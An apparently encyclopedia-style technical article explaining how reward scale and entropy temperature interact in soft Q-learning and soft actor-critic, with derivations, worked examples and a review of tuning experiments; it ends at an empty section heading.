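# Reward scale and entropy temperature in soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

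## What are reward scale and entropy temperature?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. Soft Q-learning (2017) and soft actor-critic (2018) are reinforcement learning algorithms used mainly for continuous control, such as driving a robot's motors, where an action is a set of real numbers rather than a choice from a short list. Most earlier algorithms count only reward, but these two also give the agent credit for keeping its choices random.

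Two numbers set the balance between reward and randomness. The designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant, the reward scale $c$, before learning. The entropy temperature $\alpha$, usually just called "the temperature", is the weight on randomness, in units of reward. Multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect on the optimal behaviour as dividing $\alpha$ by $c$.

### Rewards, returns and policies

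At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and speeds, the action might be a set of motor commands, and the reward might be the forward speed minus a penalty for jerky movement. The standard theory assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states.

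A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state, and stochastic otherwise.

The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a point onward, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, which designers rarely want. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone providing wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users gives the highest immediate reward, but if the battery is low, leaving to recharge may well bring a higher return.

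Many algorithms use a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Classical Q-learning estimates it for the best possible policy, using a recursion in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by $c$. The return $G_t$ becomes $cG_t$, so every policy's expected return is also multiplied by $c$. Because $c$ is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same. The best policy is therefore the same whether a robot receives 1 point per metre or 100.

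Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a more general result about lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole courses of events. Positive scaling of the reward never changes how lotteries rank by expected return. The only other changes that preserve this ranking are edits to rewards the agent can never reach and potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. The unit of utility is similarly arbitrary in expected utility theory. The result concerns which policy is best, though, and a neural network may still learn faster or slower when it has to fit larger numbers.

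### Entropy

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy with a finite set of actions, its value in state $s$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s),$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take two actions. A policy that picks each half the time has an entropy of $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, the most that two actions allow. At 90% and 10% the entropy is about 0.33 nats, at 99% and 1% about 0.06, and at full certainty it is zero. The same quantity is the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ over the actions that the policy draws. This second form is the useful one in practice, because an algorithm can estimate it from a single sampled action.

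When actions are real numbers, entropy uses a density and an integral instead of probabilities and a sum. This version is called differential entropy, and it can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has density $1/w$ and differential entropy $\log w$, which is 0.69 nats at a width of 2 and zero at a width of 1. At a width of one half, the entropy is $-0.69$ nats, even though the choice is still random. A normal distribution has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. As a distribution narrows towards a single point, its entropy falls without limit, so zero entropy has no special meaning and does not indicate a deterministic policy.

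Differential entropy also depends on the units of the action. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians raises the entropy of the same behaviour by the logarithm of the conversion factor, about 4 nats. The difference in entropy between two policies measured in the same units does not depend on which units are used.

### The maximum-entropy objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy of the policy to the reward at every step:

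$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The temperature $\alpha$ converts nats into reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one extra nat of entropy is worth 0.2 units of reward.

Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives a reward of 0. With $\alpha = 1$, always taking A scores 1, while choosing each action half the time scores 1.19, with 0.5 from reward and 0.69 from entropy. The best policy takes A about 73% of the time and scores 1.31. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the best policy takes A more than 99.99% of the time, and at $\alpha = 10$ only about 52%. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one, which counts only reward.

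The size of the rewards is arbitrary in conventional reinforcement learning, but here it matters relative to the entropy term. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out this difference in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* and note that it causes problems in practice, because a badly chosen temperature can ruin performance.

The maximum-entropy objective sums entropy over time, so the entropy of later choices counts as well as that of the current one. The agent therefore gains by heading for states in which many different actions will be acceptable. Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, also randomises the current choice in favour of better actions, but it values those actions by ordinary return. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) stress this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, the paper that introduced soft Q-learning.

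### Why one would want random behaviour

In a fully observed problem some deterministic policy always earns the highest expected return, so rewarding randomness needs a justification. The usual one is exploration, since an agent that settles early on the first decent option may never find a better one. In the soft Q-learning paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated swimming snake that earned reward for speed in either direction, with a larger reward for crossing a finish line on one side. In all their soft Q-learning runs, the snake ended up swimming towards the finish line. The comparison algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a deterministic policy and adds noise to its actions. A fifth of its policies settled on the wrong direction. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two similar-looking passages, one of them blocked. Every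 soft Q-learning policy succeeded, against 60% for DDPG. The researchers designed both tasks to penalise early commitment, so the results are evidence that entropy helps when that danger is present, but weaker evidence about tasks with one obvious route.

Another reason is that a task may have several good solutions, and keeping them all can help if the task later changes. In one experiment in the same paper, a point moves on a plane with four goals placed symmetrically around it. Over repeated attempts, the soft Q-learning policy reached all four goals, while DDPG always went to the same one. In another, after a simulated robot had learned to run in any direction, it learned to run down a particular corridor more quickly than DDPG did from scratch. Deterministic pretraining did poorly because it had settled on one arbitrary direction.

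The third common argument is robustness, and the evidence for it is looser. Haarnoja and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk on flat ground with about two hours of real-world experience. The policy also coped with a slope, a barrier of wooden blocks and a set of steps, none of which were present in training. They credit entropy maximisation, but they did not test a policy trained without the entropy term on the same obstacles, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

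*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced soft actor-critic, gives a more controlled comparison of how reliably training works. It compares five training runs on a simulated humanoid, each with a different random seed, with five runs of a deterministic variant that had no entropy term. Results varied far more between the deterministic runs. After training, however, taking the mean of the policy's action distribution usually earned more reward than sampling from it, so the randomness often helps learning more than it helps the finished policy.

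### Soft Q-learning

The objective is older than either algorithm. Versions of it appear in Todorov's work on linearly solvable control problems, Ziebart's work on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, and *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015), which presents G-learning. G-learning was meant to reduce a bias caused by noise in value estimates. Early in training, these estimates contain a lot of random error, so an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimate systematically favours actions whose values are overestimated. G-learning reduces this bias by penalising deterministic policies, and adjusts the penalty on a schedule as learning proceeds. Most of this earlier work dealt with problems small enough for a table of values, or with simple families of policies. Soft Q-learning extended the idea to neural networks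 and continuous actions without restricting the shape of the policy.

Its central object is the soft Q-function: the expected return after an action, plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of later choices, with the same discounting. The entropy of the present choice is not in it, because the action is already given. For the optimal policy it satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \int \exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)\, da',$$

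where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is the soft value of a state. Compare this with classical Q-learning, which has a plain maximum over actions in place of $V$. The formula for $V$ is a softened maximum, and it approaches the plain one as $\alpha$ goes to zero. With a finite set of actions a sum replaces the integral. In the example above, with payoffs of 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, it gives $\log(e^1 + e^0) = 1.31$, the score of the best policy. That policy is

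$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big),$$

so the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and none has zero probability.

Haarnoja and colleagues show that repeating the two updates, $Q$ from $V$ and $V$ from $Q$, converges to the correct $Q$ and $V$ under mild conditions. With continuous actions, the integral and the sampling can't be done exactly, so soft Q-learning approximates both. The agent acts and stores each experience in a memory. The algorithm then draws a random batch from the memory and estimates $V$ for each next state from a few sampled actions, weighting them to correct for how likely each was to be drawn. It adjusts the Q-network towards $r + \gamma V$. A second network takes the state and some random noise as input and outputs an action. It is trained to move a set of sampled actions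 towards high values of $Q$ while pushing them apart, so that together they approximate the distribution $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. The method's weak point is that it depends on how good this approximation is.

### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic uses the same objective as soft Q-learning but does not solve for the optimal Q-function directly. The actor network outputs the policy, and the critic network estimates the soft Q-function of the actor's current policy. Training alternates between evaluating that policy and improving it.

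In the improvement step, the actor moves towards the distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. It usually cannot match that distribution exactly, because it outputs something simple, such as a normal distribution with a mean and a spread for each motor. The algorithm therefore looks for the closest distribution of that kind by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For finite action sets and exact calculation, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that no improvement step makes the policy worse under the maximum-entropy objective, and that the process converges to the best policy the actor can represent. This guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, where the algorithm alternates small gradient steps on the actor and the critic.

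For each stored experience $(s, a, r, s')$ the critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\min_{j=1,2} \bar{Q}_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s'),$$

and training reduces the squared gap between $Q_j(s,a)$ and $y$. The term $-\alpha \log \pi(a'|s')$ is the entropy bonus for the next state, estimated from one sampled action. There are two critics, and taking the lower of their estimates counteracts a tendency to overrate actions. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of each critic, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. Because $a'$ comes from the current policy, the stored experience itself can come from much older ones, and this reuse of old data is what makes the algorithm economical with experience.

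The actor's loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is lower when the policy spreads out, and the second is lower when the policy concentrates on actions with high critic values. The temperature sets the balance between the two terms.

In the original version, Haarnoja and colleagues left $\alpha$ out of both formulas because it can always be absorbed into the rewards, and they tuned the reward scale for each task instead. Their follow-up paper put $\alpha$ back and added a procedure that adjusts it during training. On the simulated benchmarks in the original paper, soft Q-learning also learned every task, but more slowly than soft actor-critic and with a lower final return.

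Soft actor-critic is still a common starting point for robot control, though not the default. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *FlashSAC* on it, with larger networks and far fewer updates, and tested it on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. Training in simulation for a real humanoid robot took minutes with FlashSAC and hours with the usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call PPO the "de facto standard" for legged robots and say that soft actor-critic had consistently fallen short of it when thousands of simulations run in parallel. They closed the gap by changing how the policy starts out and how the critic forms its targets. Researchers may prefer soft actor-critic when learning continues on the physical machine. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real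 Robots* (2026) uses it as the main algorithm for a race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, partly because it tolerates imperfect settings.

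## Why does multiplying rewards have the same effect as dividing the temperature?

The temperature is measured in reward per nat of entropy, so it has to change whenever the unit of reward does. Suppose a designer converts rewards from pounds to pence, making every reward 100 times larger. A temperature of 0.2 pounds per nat should then become 20 pence per nat. If the designer leaves it at 0.2, randomness becomes 100 times less valuable relative to reward. Keeping the rewards in pounds and cutting the temperature to 0.002 would have the same effect on the optimal policy.

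### Factoring the objective

Take any policy $\pi$ and multiply every reward by $c$. Its score under the maximum-entropy objective becomes

$$J_{c,\alpha}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c\,r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big] = c\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \tfrac{\alpha}{c} H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big] = c\,J_{1,\alpha/c}(\pi).$$

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change a policy's entropy, which depends only on its action probabilities. If the temperature stays at $\alpha$, the policy's score with the multiplied rewards is $c$ times its score with the original rewards and a temperature of $\alpha/c$. Because $c$ is positive, the two settings rank all policies in the same order and have the same best policy.

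Haarnoja and colleagues note in a footnote to the soft Q-learning paper that $1/\alpha$ can be folded into the reward, but they keep $\alpha$ as a separate setting for convenience. Because it can be folded in, they leave $\alpha$ out of the soft actor-critic paper, where they describe the reward scale as the inverse of the temperature. The reward scale is similarly called "the reciprocal of temperature" in a footnote in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This is exactly true if the other setting stays at 1. For example, a reward scale of 5 with a temperature of 1 gives the same optimal policy as a reward scale of 1 with a temperature of 0.2. If both can vary, only the ratio of reward scale to temperature, $c/\alpha$, matters, so a scale of 10 with a temperature of 2 also gives that policy.

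The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the policy, so it also holds when the actor can output only normal distributions. The two settings still rank that smaller set of policies in the same order.

### Following the constant through the soft Bellman equation

Factoring lets us compare finished policies, but the algorithms work by estimating soft Q-values, so it helps to see how those values change too. The earlier recursion linking $Q$ and $V$ is called the soft Bellman equation.

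Ma (2023), in *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges*, derives the form of the optimal policy for a finite set of actions. In a single state, the agent wants the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s))$, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Ma adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

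$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \alpha - \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every action, they drop out when one compares two actions $a$ and $b$:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\alpha}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two actions. The right-hand side is their difference in reward divided by the temperature, which is measured in reward per nat, so the units of reward cancel. A gap of 3 units between two actions therefore determines their odds only once the temperature is known.

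Now run soft Q-iteration, the repeated updating of $V$ from $Q$ and $Q$ from $V$, on two versions of a problem. One has rewards $r$ and temperature $\alpha$. The other, marked with a prime, has rewards $cr$ and temperature $c\alpha$. Start both with $Q$ equal to zero everywhere, so that $Q'_0 = cQ_0$, and suppose that $Q'_k = cQ_k$ after $k$ rounds. Then

$$V'_k(s) = c\alpha \log \int \exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,Q_k(s,a)}{c\,\alpha}\Big)\,da = c\,V_k(s),$$

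$$Q'_{k+1}(s,a) = c\,r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[c\,V_k(s')] = c\,Q_{k+1}(s,a).$$

So if the relation holds in one round it holds in the next, and by induction it holds in every round. In the limit, $Q' = cQ$ and $V' = cV$. The optimal policy in the scaled problem is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,Q(s,a) - c\,V(s)}{c\,\alpha}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

the same as in the original. Scaling rewards and temperature together changes the numbers in the critic and nothing about the behaviour. To get from here to the claim about dividing the temperature, begin with rewards $r$ and temperature $\alpha/c$ and multiply both by $c$. The result is rewards $cr$ and temperature $\alpha$.

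The induction works only if the iteration converges to a single Q-function, which Haarnoja and colleagues prove in the appendix to the soft Q-learning paper. Adding a number $\varepsilon$ to every Q-value in a state adds exactly $\varepsilon$ to its soft value. So if two sets of Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their soft values also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and after one round of updating and discounting the gap is at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Repeated rounds shrink the gap to zero, so only one Q-function can satisfy the equation. They write the proof for $\alpha = 1$ and remark that dividing the rewards by $\alpha$ covers the general case, which itself uses the equivalence.

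Reward scale and temperature trade off in the same way when an algorithm measures randomness with something other than entropy. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, study a broad family of penalties $\Omega(\pi)$ on the policy, including negative entropy. If $\Omega^*(q)$ is the best score available in a state with action values $q$ after subtracting the penalty, then giving the penalty a weight $\alpha$, which plays the role of temperature, makes the best score $\alpha\,\Omega^*(q/\alpha)$. With negative entropy this is the soft maximum, and the identity is what allowed $c$ to be factored out of $V$ above.

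The equivalence also holds at each step of soft actor-critic. For a fixed policy, scaling $r$ and $\alpha$ by $c$ multiplies its soft Q-function by $c$, so the improvement step's target, $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, does not change. If both versions start from the same policy and every step is exact, they produce the same sequence of policies. Ma also proves that exact soft actor-critic converges to the same solution as soft Q-learning if the policy class can represent $\exp(Q/\alpha)$.

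### A single choice between two actions

In the earlier example, an agent chooses once between action A, worth 1, and action B, worth 0. There is no later state, so the soft Q-values are just the rewards. If the rewards are multiplied by $c$ and the temperature is $\alpha$, the log-odds of A over B are $c/\alpha$. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes A with probability 0.731. Multiplying the rewards by 5 raises the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 0.993. Multiplying them by 0.2 lowers the probability to 0.550, only slightly above chance. Keeping the original rewards and setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 or 5 gives the same two probabilities, respectively.

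The soft values do differ. With rewards of 5 and 0 at $\alpha = 1$, the state's soft value is 5.007, and with rewards of 1 and 0 at $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 1.001, a fifth as much. An observer could therefore tell the two settings apart from the critic's values, but not from the agent's choices.

When the agent makes a single choice, A remains the more likely action at every positive reward scale, and the scale changes only how strongly the agent favours it. When the agent makes a sequence of choices, the scale can also change which action it favours.

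### When scale reverses a preference

Suppose instead that action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives no reward and leads to a second state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes only reward should take A, because B leads to a total reward of only 0.5.

A maximum-entropy agent also counts the randomness it will be able to enjoy in the second state. The four actions there are equally good, so it picks among them uniformly, with an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.386 nats. The soft Q-values in the first state are

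$$Q(A) = 1, \qquad Q(B) = \alpha \log\!\big(4\,e^{0.5/\alpha}\big) = 0.5 + 1.386\,\alpha.$$

| Reward scale | Temperature | Q(A) | Q(B) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.886 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.639 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.386 | 0.026 |

The agent usually takes B at $\alpha = 1$, even though B earns half as much as the other action, but almost never takes it at $\alpha = 0.1$. Its preference switches at $\alpha = 0.5/1.386$, or about 0.36. Multiplying the rewards by ten at $\alpha = 1$ gives the same probabilities as dividing the temperature by ten, so with the temperature held at 1, the preference switches at a reward scale of about 2.8.

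So the reward scale can change which action the agent prefers, and how strongly. In the one-step problem, a designer could undo the effect of a low reward scale after training by always taking the most likely action. That fails here because at $\alpha = 1$ the most likely first action is B, and taking it earns 0.5 when 1 was available.

In an undiscounted, deterministic problem, the optimal policy follows each complete path with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{return}/\alpha)$. The example has five paths, one through A and four through B. At $\alpha = 1$, the path through A has probability 0.29 and each path through B has probability 0.18. The path with the highest return is still the most likely, and B is the more likely first move only because more paths run through it.

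Boltzmann exploration never favours B, because it uses ordinary Q-values, which are 1 for A and 0.5 for B whatever the temperature.

In general, an action's soft Q-value rises with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the discounted entropy the agent expects afterwards. In the example, that rate is zero for A and 1.386 for B. The ranking of two actions can reverse whenever the one that earns less allows more randomness later. With discounting, the crossover still occurs but at a different temperature, about 0.44 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

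A robot has the same motors in every state, so it never gains extra actions the way the agent in the example does, but states still differ in how much randomness it can tolerate. For example, a robot might choose between a short route across a narrow plank and a longer one along a wide path. The policy has to be precise on the plank, where a slightly wrong step means a fall, but it can vary its steps on the path with little loss of reward. A large reward scale favours the plank and a small one favours the path. Small differences in entropy also add up over long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra 0.1 nats per step, kept up indefinitely, comes to a discounted total of 10 nats, worth 2 units of reward at $\alpha = 0.2$.

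### Very low and very high temperatures

Letting $\alpha$ go to zero has the same effect on the optimal policy as letting the reward scale grow without limit. With $n$ actions, the soft value of a state lies between the highest Q-value and that value plus $\alpha \log n$. Entropy can add at most $\alpha \log n/(1-\gamma)$ to any policy's score, so the best maximum-entropy policy's ordinary return is within that amount of the best possible. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the gap is at most about 1.4 units of reward.

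Smirnova and Dohmatob use the same bound on entropy to study what happens when the temperature falls towards zero during learning. Exact versions of these algorithms converge to the ordinary optimum. If the temperature is multiplied by a factor smaller than $\gamma$ each round, they converge as fast as an algorithm with no entropy term. If the temperature falls more slowly, the error falls only as fast as the temperature.

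Lowering the temperature towards zero also settles ties between optimal policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning can have many optimal policies, but at any positive temperature there is exactly one. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a general setting, and shows that with finitely many states and actions this policy approaches a single limit as the temperature vanishes. If the entropy term favours uniform choice, as it does here, the limit is the most random of the ordinary optimal policies, with randomness averaged over the states that a policy visits.

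*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) shows the effect with a small decision tree. The agent has three first moves. One leads to a state with two options that both end in a reward of 1, another leads directly to a reward of 1, and the last leads directly to a reward of 0. As the temperature goes to zero, the agent takes these moves with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Boltzmann exploration would split evenly between the two good moves, but the maximum-entropy agent chooses each in proportion to the number of optimal paths that follow it.

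The preference can be much stronger in a longer problem. Jhaveri and colleagues ran soft Q-learning on a three-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$. As they lowered the temperature, the policy in one state collapsed onto one of two equally rewarding actions, because that action allowed more variety later. A low temperature alone therefore doesn't ensure that the agent keeps using every optimal action. They address this by estimating Q-values at one temperature and acting on them at a higher one, with the ratio between the two growing as both go to zero. With a uniform reference policy, this approaches an even choice among all the optimal actions in each state.

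With continuous actions, the value in the low-temperature limit can fall short of the best achievable reward. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of a single choice from the interval between 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 for choosing exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The best achievable reward is 1, but a policy that spreads its probability over the interval chooses exactly 0.5 with probability zero, so the limiting value is 0. The example is artificial, and the problem disappears if nearby actions have similar values. Even when the Q-values converge, the policy may not, because the errors in $Q$ may shrink only in proportion to $\alpha$, and the policy's log-odds divide those errors by $\alpha$. As far as Jhaveri and colleagues know, nobody has proved that the optimal policies converge in general continuous problems.

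At the opposite extreme, as $\alpha$ goes to infinity or the reward scale goes to zero, reward stops mattering and the agent maximises entropy alone. It chooses uniformly in every state if every state offers the same actions and the task never ends, because then no action leads to more randomness than another. Otherwise it favours actions that lead to more possible paths. In the two-step example, the probability of B approaches 4/5 because four of the five paths go through B. In Rahme and Adams's tree, the three moves get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

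*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that receive no external reward and seek only variety in their future paths. These agents favour an action that leads to a state with many options, but give it almost no weight if all those options lead to absorbing states, which the agent can never leave.

### Adding a constant to every reward

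Adding the same number $b$ to every reward, unlike multiplying every reward by a constant, requires no change in temperature if the task never ends. Every return rises by $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the agent does. Every Q-value and every soft value therefore rises by that amount, so the difference $Q - V$, which determines the policy, stays the same. The policy also stays the same if every episode lasts the same number of steps.

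Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy if the policy affects when the episode ends, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. Suppose we add 1 to every reward in the two-step example. Action A now earns 2, while action B earns 1 on the first step and 1.5 on the second, for a total of 2.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of B rises from 0.026 to 0.998. An agent that ignored entropy would also switch to B, so the shift has changed the task. Designers often do this on purpose, for example by subtracting 1 point per step from a maze-running agent's reward so that it looks for a quick way out.

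*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how a constant can be added to rewards by accident. When an algorithm infers rewards from people's preferences between segments of behaviour, the data may not determine this constant. If episodes vary in length, different constants can make different policies optimal, for example by changing whether finishing an episode gives a higher return than continuing. One solution is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with zero reward, so that the other rewards are measured relative to that zero.

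The theory of potential shaping explains why endings make the difference. Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any trajectory, these additions cancel except for one term at the start and one at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the result for ordinary reinforcement learning, including the condition that the end term must not depend on the agent's actions in episodic tasks. The usual way to guarantee this is to set $\Phi$ to zero in every terminal state.

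Shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. This doesn't change the soft policy, because $V(s)$ also falls by $\Phi(s)$, but some other ways of choosing actions are sensitive to the shift. Adding $b$ to every reward is shaping with $\Phi = -b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This is valid in a task that never ends, but in an episodic task it breaks the rule that $\Phi$ must be zero at the end, and an agent that can choose when to finish can increase its return by changing the episode's length.

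Adjusting the temperature can undo a change in reward scale, but in general it cannot undo the effect of adding a constant to every reward. The entropy bonus can itself act like an added constant when it stays roughly the same from step to step.

### What the equivalence assumes

Multiplying rewards has the same effect as dividing the temperature only if every reward is multiplied by the same factor. For the walking robot described earlier, doubling both the speed term and the penalty for jerky movement changes the reward scale. Doubling only the speed term makes the penalty smaller relative to it, which changes the task, and no change in temperature can compensate for that. Clipping large rewards to a maximum is not scaling either, because it reduces some rewards and leaves others unchanged.

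The argument also assumes that $\alpha$ is constant. If the temperature changes during training, the two versions match only if their reward-to-temperature ratios are equal throughout. Even then, halving $\alpha$ partway through a run is not quite the same as doubling the rewards from that moment on, because the rewards in the replay buffer and the critic's estimates are still at the old scale. The designer would have to double those as well.

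Finally, the equivalence applies to exact optimisation. The induction assumes that each round computes $V$ and $Q$ exactly in every state, and the factoring argument concerns the best policy, whether or not an algorithm finds it. If two training runs have the same reward-to-temperature ratio but one has rewards 100 times larger, they share the same optimal policy, but their neural networks and optimisers have to handle numbers of very different sizes.

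## How much does reward scale change what soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic learn?

Reward scale can determine whether these algorithms learn a task at all. If the scale is too small, the policy stays close to random, and if it is too large, the policy settles early on one way of acting, often a mediocre one. The right setting varies widely by task, and researchers have chosen temperatures from 0.001 to 10.

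### The 2018 reward-scale experiment

In the original soft actor-critic paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant-v1, at several reward scales with the temperature fixed at 1. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and made little use of the reward signal, so it performed badly. With large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it explored too little. An intermediate scale gave faster learning and a better final result.

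After a short trial, a designer could pick a scale that is too large because it looks good early on. The experiment covers a single task, and Haarnoja and colleagues do not say how many training runs it includes. It is good evidence for the general pattern but weak evidence about the best scale.

The table below lists the scales they chose for their main benchmarks, with the equivalent temperatures for unscaled rewards. The last column helps interpret these temperatures. Halving the spread of one motor command lowers the policy's entropy by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, so halving the spread of all $n$ commands reduces the entropy bonus by $0.69\,n\alpha$ units of reward per step.

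| Task | Motor commands | Reward scale | Equivalent temperature | Cost of halving every spread, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Ant | 8 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
| Humanoid-v1 | 17 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid (rllab) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.46 |

The two humanoids come from different software libraries and have similar bodies, yet their tuned scales differ by a factor of two.

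If the value of a motor command falls off quadratically around the best setting, raising the reward scale fourfold, from 5 to 20, halves the standard deviation of the commands the policy chooses. In this case $Q = Q_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}k a^2$, where $a$ is the distance from the best setting and $k$ measures how sharply the value falls. The distribution proportional to $\exp(cQ/\alpha)$, where $c$ is the reward scale, is then normal with variance $\alpha/(ck)$, so a hundredfold increase in scale cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. This calculation ignores the effect of later entropy on the Q-function, which can also change which action the agent prefers, but it explains why moderate errors in scale are often tolerable and errors of several orders of magnitude are not.

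Haarnoja and colleagues reported that reward scale was the only soft actor-critic setting that needed tuning in practice. This was an advantage over DDPG, which had a reputation for being sensitive to many settings. Reward scale still had to be tuned for every new task, using long training runs because early progress can mislead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the temperature among soft actor-critic's most important settings.

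### Temperatures in soft Q-learning

In the 2017 soft Q-learning experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues set the temperature directly. They used 10 for the task in which a point could move to any of four goals, and 0.1 for the swimming snake, the maze and the pretraining of the four-legged robot. The hundredfold difference in temperature doesn't measure how much more randomly the point behaved than the snake, because the tasks use different reward units and an episode lasted 20 steps in the four-goal task and 500 in the others.

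They also pretrained the four-legged robot at temperatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with a reward for speed in any direction, and plotted its paths for several random seeds. As the temperature fell, the robot focused more on reward and covered more of the ground. At 0.01, however, its paths bunched in fewer directions.

More randomness in the motor commands therefore did not always make the robot explore more of its surroundings, probably because a legged robot has to coordinate its joints to travel, and heavy noise in each joint disrupts that coordination. The plots allow only a visual comparison and don't show which temperature would help most on a later task. Haarnoja and colleagues also added separate noise to the actions in all their soft Q-learning experiments, so the temperature was not the only source of randomness during training.

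### Why no single value suits every task

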